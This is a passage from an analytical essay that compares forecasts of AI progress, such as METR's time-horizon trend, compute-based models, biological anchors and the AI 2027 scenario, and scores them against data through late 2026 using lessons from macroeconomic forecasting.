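Epoch described this model as "fundamentally extrapolative", because it projects past trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, slowing some of them as they approach assumed limits. Those inputs are exogenous, in the sense used for the two-equation economy. Two related models make some of them endogenous. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson assumed that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020. He divided AI research into many tasks. As AI takes over more of them, research speeds up and makes AI more capable still. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, is the closest of these forecasts to a DSGE model because it adds a model of the whole economy in which investment responds to economic conditions.

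### Adding inputs to METR's trend

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) combines the two approaches. It forecasts, among other things, when an AI could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Its developers used METR's horizons instead of the brain to set the requirement because they thought benchmarks had become better evidence. They begin by extending METR's line and guessing what horizon an automated coder would need. They consider it reasonable to extend the line for at least a few years, citing the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has.

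Forecasters then adjust the trend line for three reasons. Growth in compute and research staff may slow, bending the trend down, and AI may speed up AI research, bending it up. Also, if a future AI can do tasks of any length, its horizon is infinite, so at some point the horizon must grow faster than any exponential.

The last change has a large effect. Suppose the horizon is one hour and the next doubling takes 7 months. If every later doubling takes as long, the horizon reaches a working month in 4.3 years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it gets there in 3.2 years and becomes infinite after 5.8. If each takes 10% longer, it gets there in 6.0 years. The actual model applies this idea to effective compute instead of calendar time, but it is similarly sensitive. According to the later note for METR, changing this one parameter, about which there is little data, can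 move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The developers say that many of their parameter values are intuitive guesses. They also found that their forecasts depended more on how they built the model than on new evidence. With median parameters, their previous model forecast a closely related milestone, the superhuman coder, for January 2027, and the new one forecast it for December 2031. Slower growth in compute and staff, the compute needed for experiments, and revised parameter values each added about one of the five years. The other two or so came from AI speeding up research less before that milestone. The old model had implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research work, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, whereas in the new one ideas get harder to find. A forecaster who extends METR's line can't make this kind of mistake, but only because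 that method doesn't model research.

### Why horizon growth might follow compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a much smaller model. They assume that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute E. Their equation for this, a standard one in the economics of innovation, amounts to

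growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

where k is a constant. More experiments make algorithms improve faster, and λ measures by how much. Dividing by A^β means that each further improvement is harder to find than the last.

Suppose E grows at a constant rate. If A^β grows more slowly than E^λ, the right-hand side rises and algorithms improve faster. If A^β grows more quickly, they improve more slowly. Progress therefore settles at the rate at which the two grow equally fast:

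growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues say that with compute growing as fast as it has, half of this adjustment takes only months.

Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Effective compute grows at the growth rate of C plus that of A. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

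From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, horizon growth will halve when compute growth halves.

For example, let γ be 0.5 and λ/β be 1, close to the estimates of 0.45 and 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues use in one of their checks. If compute doubles every 7 months, algorithms also become twice as efficient every 7 months, so effective compute quadruples. Since γ is 0.5, the horizon grows with the square root of effective compute, so it doubles. Growing from one hour to a working month takes 7.4 doublings, or 4.3 years. If compute instead doubles every 14 months, algorithms eventually slow to the same pace. The horizon then doubles every 14 months, and the same growth takes 8.6 years.

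A slowdown that starts later causes shorter delays, and it delays distant milestones most. If compute growth halves after three years, the horizon has already reached about 35 hours. It reaches a working month after 5.6 years, a delay of 1.3 years. METR found that horizons at an 80% success rate were about five times shorter than at 50%. Reaching a working month at 80% therefore takes another 2.3 doublings, all at the slower pace, and the delay grows to 2.7 years. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The horizon at 50% then reaches a working month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the horizon at 80% reaches it 7 years later than on the trend.

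The most debatable assumption is that only compute limits research. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems that do research improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats a version of this scenario as uncertain but quite possible. Adding human researchers to the small model changes little. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers, whose number and skill also depend on effective compute, could change the result far more.

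### Two exponential trends

The derivation assumes from the start that compute drives capability, rather than showing it from data. Whitfill and colleagues left calendar time out of both equations, much as an economist leaves rainfall out of the demand for a crop. We can't confirm this choice from the 2019 to 2025 record, because compute grew exponentially over the same years. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, training compute for leading language models doubled every 6 to 10 months.

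Suppose compute and the horizon both doubled every 7 months without interruption. One forecaster says compute caused all the growth in the horizon. Another says progress came with time, as researchers learned from one another, and would have happened with any amount of compute. A third gives each cause half the credit. All three explanations fit the record perfectly, and their forecasts differ only if compute stops growing at that rate.

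| Share of horizon growth caused by compute | Doubling time while compute doubles every 7 months | Doubling time if compute growth halves | Time from one hour to a working month after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 months | 14 months | 8.6 years |
| Half | 7 months | 9.3 months | 5.7 years |
| None | 7 months | 7 months | 4.3 years |

This is the identification problem that Koopmans illustrated with his prankster. More years of smooth growth wouldn't help, because they would add points to the same line. The amount of training data has also risen over time, so a fourth forecaster could credit the data. A researcher needs compute to vary for reasons unrelated to the date to tell these explanations apart.

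### Models of different sizes

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained at about the same time with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute, so larger models should have longer horizons only if compute matters. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

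They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also measured horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They then fitted one slope to all the data, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (an R² of 0.906).

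The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the biggest model. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error according to a published scaling law, which raised the R² to 0.949.

This is evidence that training compute matters apart from the passage of time, and it rules out the last row of the table as a description of these models. But the 30 points are far from independent, because there are only two model families and the same few models appear under several benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, and they add that it can't distinguish their theory from others in which γ is constant. Fithian finds that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally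 hard for AI. If he is right, a given increase in effective compute should lengthen the horizon much more within that range than outside it, so γ can't be exactly constant.

The comparison also tests only half of the theory. Every model in a family uses the same algorithms, so the results can't show whether algorithms improve more slowly when there is less compute for experiments. The slope within each family would be the same even if algorithms improved with time alone, but halving compute growth would then give 5.7 years (the middle row of the table) instead of 8.6.

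Nobody observes the efficiency of algorithms directly, so Whitfill and colleagues inferred it. They took the growth in effective compute that would explain the rise in horizons and subtracted the growth in training compute. The remainder implies that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. This is close to an earlier estimate by other researchers, but the 95% range runs from about 2 to 37. The remainder also includes anything else that lengthened horizons, such as better training data.

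### The fitted step in compute-based forecasts

Compute-based forecasts treat spending, chips and algorithms separately, and some describe decisions or mechanisms. Most still rely on a curve fitted to past AI models to predict capability from compute.

| Forecast | What it projects | How it gets to capability |
|---|---|---|
| METR's line | Time horizon over calendar time | Measures it directly |
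| Biological anchors | Spending, price of computing, algorithms | Comparison with biology |
| Epoch AI's 2023 model | Spending, price of computing, algorithms | Fitted scaling law and a judgement about human readers |
| Davidson's model and *GATE* | The same inputs, partly driven by AI itself | Comparison with biology, plus assumptions about which tasks AI automates |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Compute, research staff, automation of research | METR's horizons, extended by a fitted curve |
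| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute for training and experiments | Power law fitted to past horizons |

Most compute-based forecasts of AI are semi-structural, like the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model. They depend heavily on a fitted curve, which converts every claim about chips into a claim about what AI can do. The main exception is forecasts based on biological anchors, which replace the curve with a guess about how much we can learn about AI from the brain.

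Whitfill and colleagues showed how much a forecast can depend on the choice of curve. They fitted the two families with a second curve, in which γ falls as compute grows, and it matched the data slightly better than the power law did (R² of 0.972 against 0.949). With OpenAI's projected compute, the power law puts a horizon of one working week 2 years later than the trend does, and the second curve puts it 7 years later.

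## How the two kinds of AI forecast have done

Only later data can show which curve was right, and AI forecasters have little of it so far. Economists score forecasts against a naive benchmark, which works for AI only if the forecaster named a date and a quantity that someone later measured. Most forecasts of time horizons meet this condition. Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy or replace a company's researchers can't be scored this way yet, because those events haven't happened. For these, we can check only the inputs, the intermediate steps and how often the forecasters changed their minds.

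### METR's line after twenty months

When METR published its line in March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table shows what three simple rules, starting from one hour, would have forecast for that month. A miss of one doubling means the forecast was half the measured horizon.

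| Rule | Forecast for November 2026 | Miss, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 4.8 |
| METR's line (doubling every 207 days) | 7.7 hours | 1.8 |
| Trend of 2024 alone (doubling every 143 days) | 19 hours | 0.5 |

METR's line easily beat the no-change forecast, but almost any rising line would have. The other rule Christ used, which repeats the latest change, is a better benchmark for a series that keeps growing. METR's line is a version of that rule that uses six years of growth instead of one. The more recent trend gave the better forecast, as Clements and Hendry would predict for a series whose growth rate had shifted.

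The better choice wasn't obvious at the time, because the faster trend depended on only a few models. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He had earlier thought there were good arguments that much more reinforcement learning could bring horizons to 8 hours by that summer. Developers did scale it up, but the jump didn't come, so that argument from inputs overestimated progress. A later argument from inputs, in *METR Time Horizons*, may have underestimated it by forecasting that growth of tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027. As of November 2026, the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, though the forecast has another year to run.

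If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach a working month around September 2027, well before the range METR gave around its central estimate of mid-2029.

### Looking for a bend in the curve

A forecaster who suspects that a trend is changing can fit a different curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a plateau was as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that growth had been fastest in June 2025 and had slowed since. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

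Much of this advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so mistaking 2 seconds for 4 counts as much as mistaking one hour for two. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, which makes errors of a few seconds negligible and lets the latest few models determine the curve. Their S-shaped curve grows fastest at half its final height, so placing that point in mid-2025, when the best horizon was about two hours, implied a ceiling of about four. By January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours.

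Ge and colleagues' second model multiplied two S-shaped curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for the gains from training them to reason step by step. It stayed close to METR's line until July 2026, when that line was at about 5 hours, and then levelled off. The 27 hours measured in November therefore contradicts this forecast too. But the forecast was conditional on no new breakthrough as large as reasoning, and a supporter could say there has been one. Ge and colleagues presented the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and asked others to check it against later data.

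Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test closer to the ones economists use. Epoch's researchers compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, scored its forecasts of later AI models, added one more data point and repeated the process. The main score was the root-mean-square error for AI models released within the following six months.

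On three of the four measures (Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a mathematics index), two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did better than a single line. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test didn't establish the growth rate. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools allowed, showed no acceleration, but Epoch had only about a year of data on it from before reasoning models, too little to be sure of detecting any.

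The winning curve had some help from hindsight in this test. Each forecast used only earlier data, but Epoch already knew to divide the series at reasoning models, which nobody could have known in early 2024. Gürkaynak and colleagues found the same problem with Smets and Wouters's model. If anything, later data have so far favoured the faster line. In November 2026 Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

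### Forecasters who allowed for both trends

On January 14, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend gave somewhat under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent growth might be faster. In early February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but in March she wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

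November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. Another six weeks at the same pace would bring it to about 35 hours, still within her range. This suggests that she relied too much on one imprecise measurement when she corrected her forecast, though it doesn't prove the original was right, because the new tasks are different from the ones she was forecasting.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Most forecasters on a panel he had joined expected the horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had predicted 6 hours, which still looked about right. He did much worse on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, where he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and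 94% by September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he didn't know whether growth would stay at its faster pace after 2024 or return to the older one, so he often chose something in between. He also treated equal percentage-point gains as equally hard. Suppose the odds that an AI solves a problem double every four months. A score of 5% then becomes 30% after a year and 77% after two, but a forecaster who expects the same 25-point gain in the second year would predict 55%.

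Some experts were much further off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Progress was faster than expected on only some measures. Todd forecast that leading AI companies would have combined annual revenue of 225 billion dollars by the end of 2026, a figure he now thinks may have been too high. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of forecasting geopolitical questions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 90 billion by then, but the two companies passed 100 billion in July.

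### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050 for transformative AI, and by 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040. Davidson's model also pointed to about 2040 for AI that could do all cognitive work. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges the premises of Cotra's report impressively correct but its conclusion twenty years too late. Transformative AI as she defined it hasn't arrived, so the judgment about her conclusion compares an old forecast with newer ones. Her premises are easier to check, because she expected the compute available for training to keep growing at about its past rate.

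Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result roughly every two to three years. Her forecast depends heavily on this assumption, as a calculation with partly invented numbers shows. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. If training compute grows 1.9-fold a year and algorithms become 1.32 times as efficient each year (halving the compute needed every two and a half years), effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year and reaches the requirement in 2050. If algorithms instead become 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, the date is around 2035. The 95% range of that estimate, from 2 to 37, gives dates from 2041 to 2026.

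*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* instead blames Cotra's estimate of the compute that human-level AI requires, which it calls the hard part. In the example, an estimate a thousand times too high would delay the forecast date by seven or eight years at the original growth rate, but only about four at the faster one. So the algorithm estimate could account for more of the twenty years, though the two errors are hard to tell apart because nobody observes either quantity directly. Both errors concern how compute converts to capability. Cotra did better on training compute itself, which people can measure.

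### The AI 2027 model and its critics

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its main authors considered that date plausible, though not their median, and published a timelines model to support it.

A computational physicist criticized the model after going through its code. Nearly half of the model's weight was on a curve in which the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. Another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. With a constant doubling time, the same change would have added 36 doublings and delayed the date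 by more than 13 years.

The critic also objected that the model treated the 10% as certain. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, disagreed with the broader methodological objections but accepted several specific ones. He withdrew an argument about the delay between training and release because it supported the opposite conclusion, and a later version of the model let the 10% vary.

We can partly check the two curves against later data. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, an 80% horizon that doubles at a constant rate of once every 4.5 months reaches about 6 hours at the end of 2026. On the accelerating curve, it reaches about 16 hours, before the model's further adjustment for AI speeding up research. If Todd is right that 6 hours is about on track, the constant rate was the better forecast for these 21 months. But the doubling time did fall from METR's original seven months,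 so the developers were right to expect faster growth than the long-run trend.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

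The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting each individual prediction equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. In July 2026 the group raised its figure to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%, but by then it had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly.

This record also helps separate errors about inputs from errors about what those inputs produce. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that compute had grown mostly as predicted, but that AI was speeding up software research much less than predicted. The main shortfall was therefore in what the inputs produced. The size of the largest training run may be an exception, since they thought no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were very unsure of this because companies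 rarely publish such figures.

Even the original forecast can be hard to establish. Progress on the time horizon, for example, was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the scenario's published graph, which contained an error.

### A year of revisions

The group replaced that model in December 2025 with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, and its forecasts have changed several times since. Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland first forecast when an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's programmers, would arrive. Their later forecasts are for a superhuman AI researcher, roughly one good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

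| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to the time horizon. The forecasters cut their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Neither change concerned the supply of compute. Errors in METR's trend carry over to any model that starts from it, however carefully that model treats chips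 and research staff.

In August the group changed its conversion method. It gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The forecast dates became only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that the new method, the old one and a third based on revenue gave him nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the parameters of all three, so they weren't independent.

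The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which they took to mean that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

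They then kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simple extrapolations of other trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Unlike most of the simple extrapolations, the full model allows AI to speed up its own development, so their dates differed by up to about a year and a half even given the same evidence.

If a forecaster uses all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of her next revision. All three revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier, which might mean the group reacts too slowly to good results. But three revisions would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time, and the previous revision, in December 2025, went the other way when the new model put the arrival of the superhuman coder almost five years later than the old one had.

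### Slower chip growth and faster horizons

Whitfill and colleagues predict that horizon growth slows when compute growth does, and forecasters can test this without waiting for a milestone. Meese and Rogoff tested exchange rate models by giving them the actual values of their inputs, and chip data allow a rough version of that test.

Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate fell by about half. If the horizon's growth rate had also halved, its doubling time would have risen from 7 months to 14, but it fell to 3.6 months.

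Quarterly sales are a harsh test, though, because companies keep using the chips they already have. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that total installed capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts growth in the latest year at 2.6-fold. If these figures are comparable, the growth rate still moved in the wrong direction, but it fell by only about a fifth, which would lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to almost 9.

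Li's other estimate fits the theory better. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in that year, because newer chips run them much more efficiently than you would expect from their raw speed. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on repeatedly running a model on practice tasks, so this capacity may be the better measure of research compute. If it had previously grown 3.3-fold a year, proportionality would predict a doubling time of about 5.5 months, which would explain some but not all of the acceleration.

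World totals are also a poor guide to how much compute one company can use for research. Suppose a company has 5% of the world's computing power and uses 40% of its share for research. A year later, the world total is 2.5 times as large, and the company has 8% of it and uses half of its share for research. Its research compute has grown fivefold, twice the growth factor of the world total. If the company instead needs a larger share of its compute to serve customers, its research compute can grow more slowly than the world total. Testing the theory properly would require several years of the companies' own records.

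METR had access to some private records at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute didn't explain the company's recent acceleration, but Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public version.

The acceleration does not appear to come from the way time horizons measure difficulty, at least for the tasks Fithian studied. He found that time horizons rise too easily between 2 and 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes his curve is close to the straight line METR assumes. Leading models had passed 30 minutes by the end of 2024, so his correction would lower the estimate of progress before 2025 and make the later acceleration look larger.

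So horizon growth has probably not followed the growth of chip supply, even roughly, since 2024. Better training methods may have increased the gain from each unit of compute, or AI may have begun to speed up research. Either would break the constant relation that Whitfill and colleagues assumed, but their comparison of models of different sizes still shows that compute matters.

### How much the record can show

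These forecasts cover many quantities but provide few independent tests. Within two months, Claude Opus 4.6 raised METR's time-horizon estimate, led Cotra to correct her forecast and contributed to a change in AI Futures' forecast dates. The success of reasoning models affected nearly every forecast made before 2025. Counting each of these misses separately would overstate the evidence, as would treating twenty forecasts of the same recession as twenty independent tests.

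The measures have also changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) didn't include new estimates for models from before 2023, so METR had to join old and new results to compare long-run trends. In November METR changed the tasks again. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises the estimated horizons by 28% to 47% but doesn't change the doubling time much. A bias that affected the doubling time would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short for a typical expert, and METR would have understated recent growth.

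A forecast can also be accurate about the tests and wrong about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons implied by benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag behind the tests by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that pace between June and October, so the lag may be increasing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a similar weakness in METR's own results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

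Despite these problems, some conclusions seem safe. Forecasts that extended the trend of 2019 to 2025, or expected an early plateau, underestimated progress on software tasks that a computer can check. Extending the more recent trend worked better, as it often does in economics after a lasting shift. The compute-based forecasters projected compute fairly well but made larger errors in converting it to capability, for which they relied on curves fitted to past models or on guesses.

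The record doesn't show that direct extrapolation is the better method overall. The two kinds of forecast rarely had the same target, and some of the compute-based ones took their starting trend from METR. The two kinds should differ most when the growth of compute changes sharply. Whitfill and colleagues expect such a change to begin around 2028, so their main forecast hasn't yet been properly tested.

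## Which lessons carry over to AI

Until the growth of compute changes sharply, AI forecasters have to rely partly on evidence from fields with longer records. Macroeconomics has one of the longest, but some of its lessons held for reasons that don't apply to AI.

### Beating a simple forecast

Macroeconomists learned not to trust a detailed model until it had forecast more accurately than a naive rule. This was a good test because the models estimated many coefficients from little data, so they could go wrong in many ways, and because economists could score them on many forecasts of the same quantity.

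AI forecasters have even less data. METR fitted its original line, which has 2 coefficients, to 12 AI models. By the same arithmetic used for the equation with 29 coefficients, the typical error of such a line in new data is about 1.1 times the unpredictable noise. With 6 coefficients it's about 1.4 times, even if all six belong in the equation, and forecasting far beyond the data makes both errors larger. Most builders of compute-based models choose such numbers by judgement instead of estimating them, which works like the prior in a Bayesian VAR. A prior can be badly wrong, though, so it's still worth comparing these models with a simple line.

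Forecasts from detailed models of AI progress should be compared with an extrapolation of the recent trend. A model that forecasts when AI will replace a company's researchers usually also implies a time horizon for next year (the length of tasks AI will be able to complete), and its builders could publish that figure beside the one from the trend. If the model's one-year forecasts are repeatedly less accurate than the trend's, its extra detail gives little reason to trust its five-year forecasts.

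This doesn't work where there is no trend to extend, which was Erdil's objection. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI an anomaly because people and AI systems that forecast other subjects very well have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published a solution in September. A naive forecast based on the past rate of such solutions would have been about zero, which is worse than 5%, and beating it would have proved very little.

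### A jump or a new rate

Giving more weight to recent data after a break makes sense if the change lasts. AI's faster trend since 2024 has lasted so far, and forecasters who extended it did better than those who used the longer record. But a rising series can break either by jumping once and then continuing at its old pace, or by starting to grow faster. After a jump, the forecaster should restart the old trend from the new level. If she instead extends a growth rate measured across the jump, she forecasts that the jump will keep recurring.

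*Over eight months of progress in two* gives an example from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, scored about 161, well above the earlier trend. Anthropic estimated the speedup using different models as the start of the new trend. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. Starting one model later, from Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. These two estimates lead to very different forecasts for a year later.

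| Interpretation | Points per year after April 2026 | Score in April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 15.5 | 177 |
| New rate since Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 190 |
| New rate since Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 228 |

The last row depends almost entirely on one strong model. By November, METR had about six more months of data and estimated that growth had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is close to the lower of Anthropic's two figures.

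Within six months, a forecaster would have had some evidence of whether scores had jumped or started rising at a new rate, but she would have needed several more models to be confident. At six months, she would have expected a score of 169 after a jump and 175 under the slower of the two new rates. If models typically scatter around their trend by 3 points, a score of 175 favours the new rate by about nine to one. But the 161 may also have been 3 points too high or too low, and allowing for that reduces the odds to about three to one.

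A forecaster would also have needed data on the right models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that data on the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the pace of progress, but that this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Economists making real-time forecasts lack data that statisticians haven't yet collected or corrected, whereas AI forecasters may lack data that a company already has.

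### A Lucas critique for AI

Lucas wrote about households and firms, and extending his argument to AI developers is an inference. Like the original argument, it assumes that a forecaster's estimated relation partly describes decisions and that those decisions depend on what people expect.

The relation between compute and capability partly reflects developers' decisions about algorithms, model size, the amount of data, and how to divide chips between training, experiments and inference (running finished models). Suppose a developer can reach the same capability in two ways. A large model takes 100 units of compute to train and 1 unit per million tasks. A small model takes 150 units to train, because it has to learn from more data, but only half a unit per million tasks. If the developer expects to perform 200 million tasks, the large model uses 300 units in total and the small one 250, so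 the developer builds the small one. A forecaster who studies such models will conclude that this capability requires 150 units of training compute, although 100 would be enough.

The government then caps training runs at 100 units. She predicts that developers will fall short of the capability. Instead they build the large model, reach the same capability and pay more to run it. The relation she estimated was accurate, but it reflected a choice that made sense only without the cap.

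The same relation can shift even without a limit on training. If a chip shortage leads the developer to expect only 60 million tasks, the large model would use 160 units of compute in total and the small one 180. The developer therefore builds the large model, and the training compute used to reach this capability again falls from 150 to 100 units.

Developers also have to look years ahead. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes companies that invest, see the returns and then reconsider. It estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and releasing a product. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times moves the date to about 2035.

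With lead times like these, a cap due to start in 2029 could change projects that begin in 2027. It could even raise compute at first if developers, like the firms in Lucas's tax credit example, hurry to buy chips and finish large training runs before the deadline. A forecaster who watched only the trend might conclude that the announcement had no effect or the opposite of its intended effect.

So the logic carries over, but as in macroeconomics it doesn't show how large the shift would be. When a developer trains several sizes of model by the same method, the gain from extra compute should be fairly stable, because it depends mostly on the technology, which Lucas expected to stay the same when policy changed. The choice of method and the share of chips that goes to training are more likely to change. The trend in capability over time combines all of these with the growth of compute, so a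 cap would probably disrupt that trend more than it would disrupt the gain from compute within one family of models. That is a reason to prefer a compute-based forecast for this question, but only a tentative one. Estrella and Fuhrer tested equations that economists had designed to survive a change of policy, and found them less stable than the backward-looking ones.

### Export controls as a test

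The closest thing to a natural experiment is the American restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. It reduced the compute that Chinese developers could expect to have, without reducing it for their American rivals. If capability depended on compute in a fixed way, we could calculate from the shortage how far Chinese models should be behind American ones.

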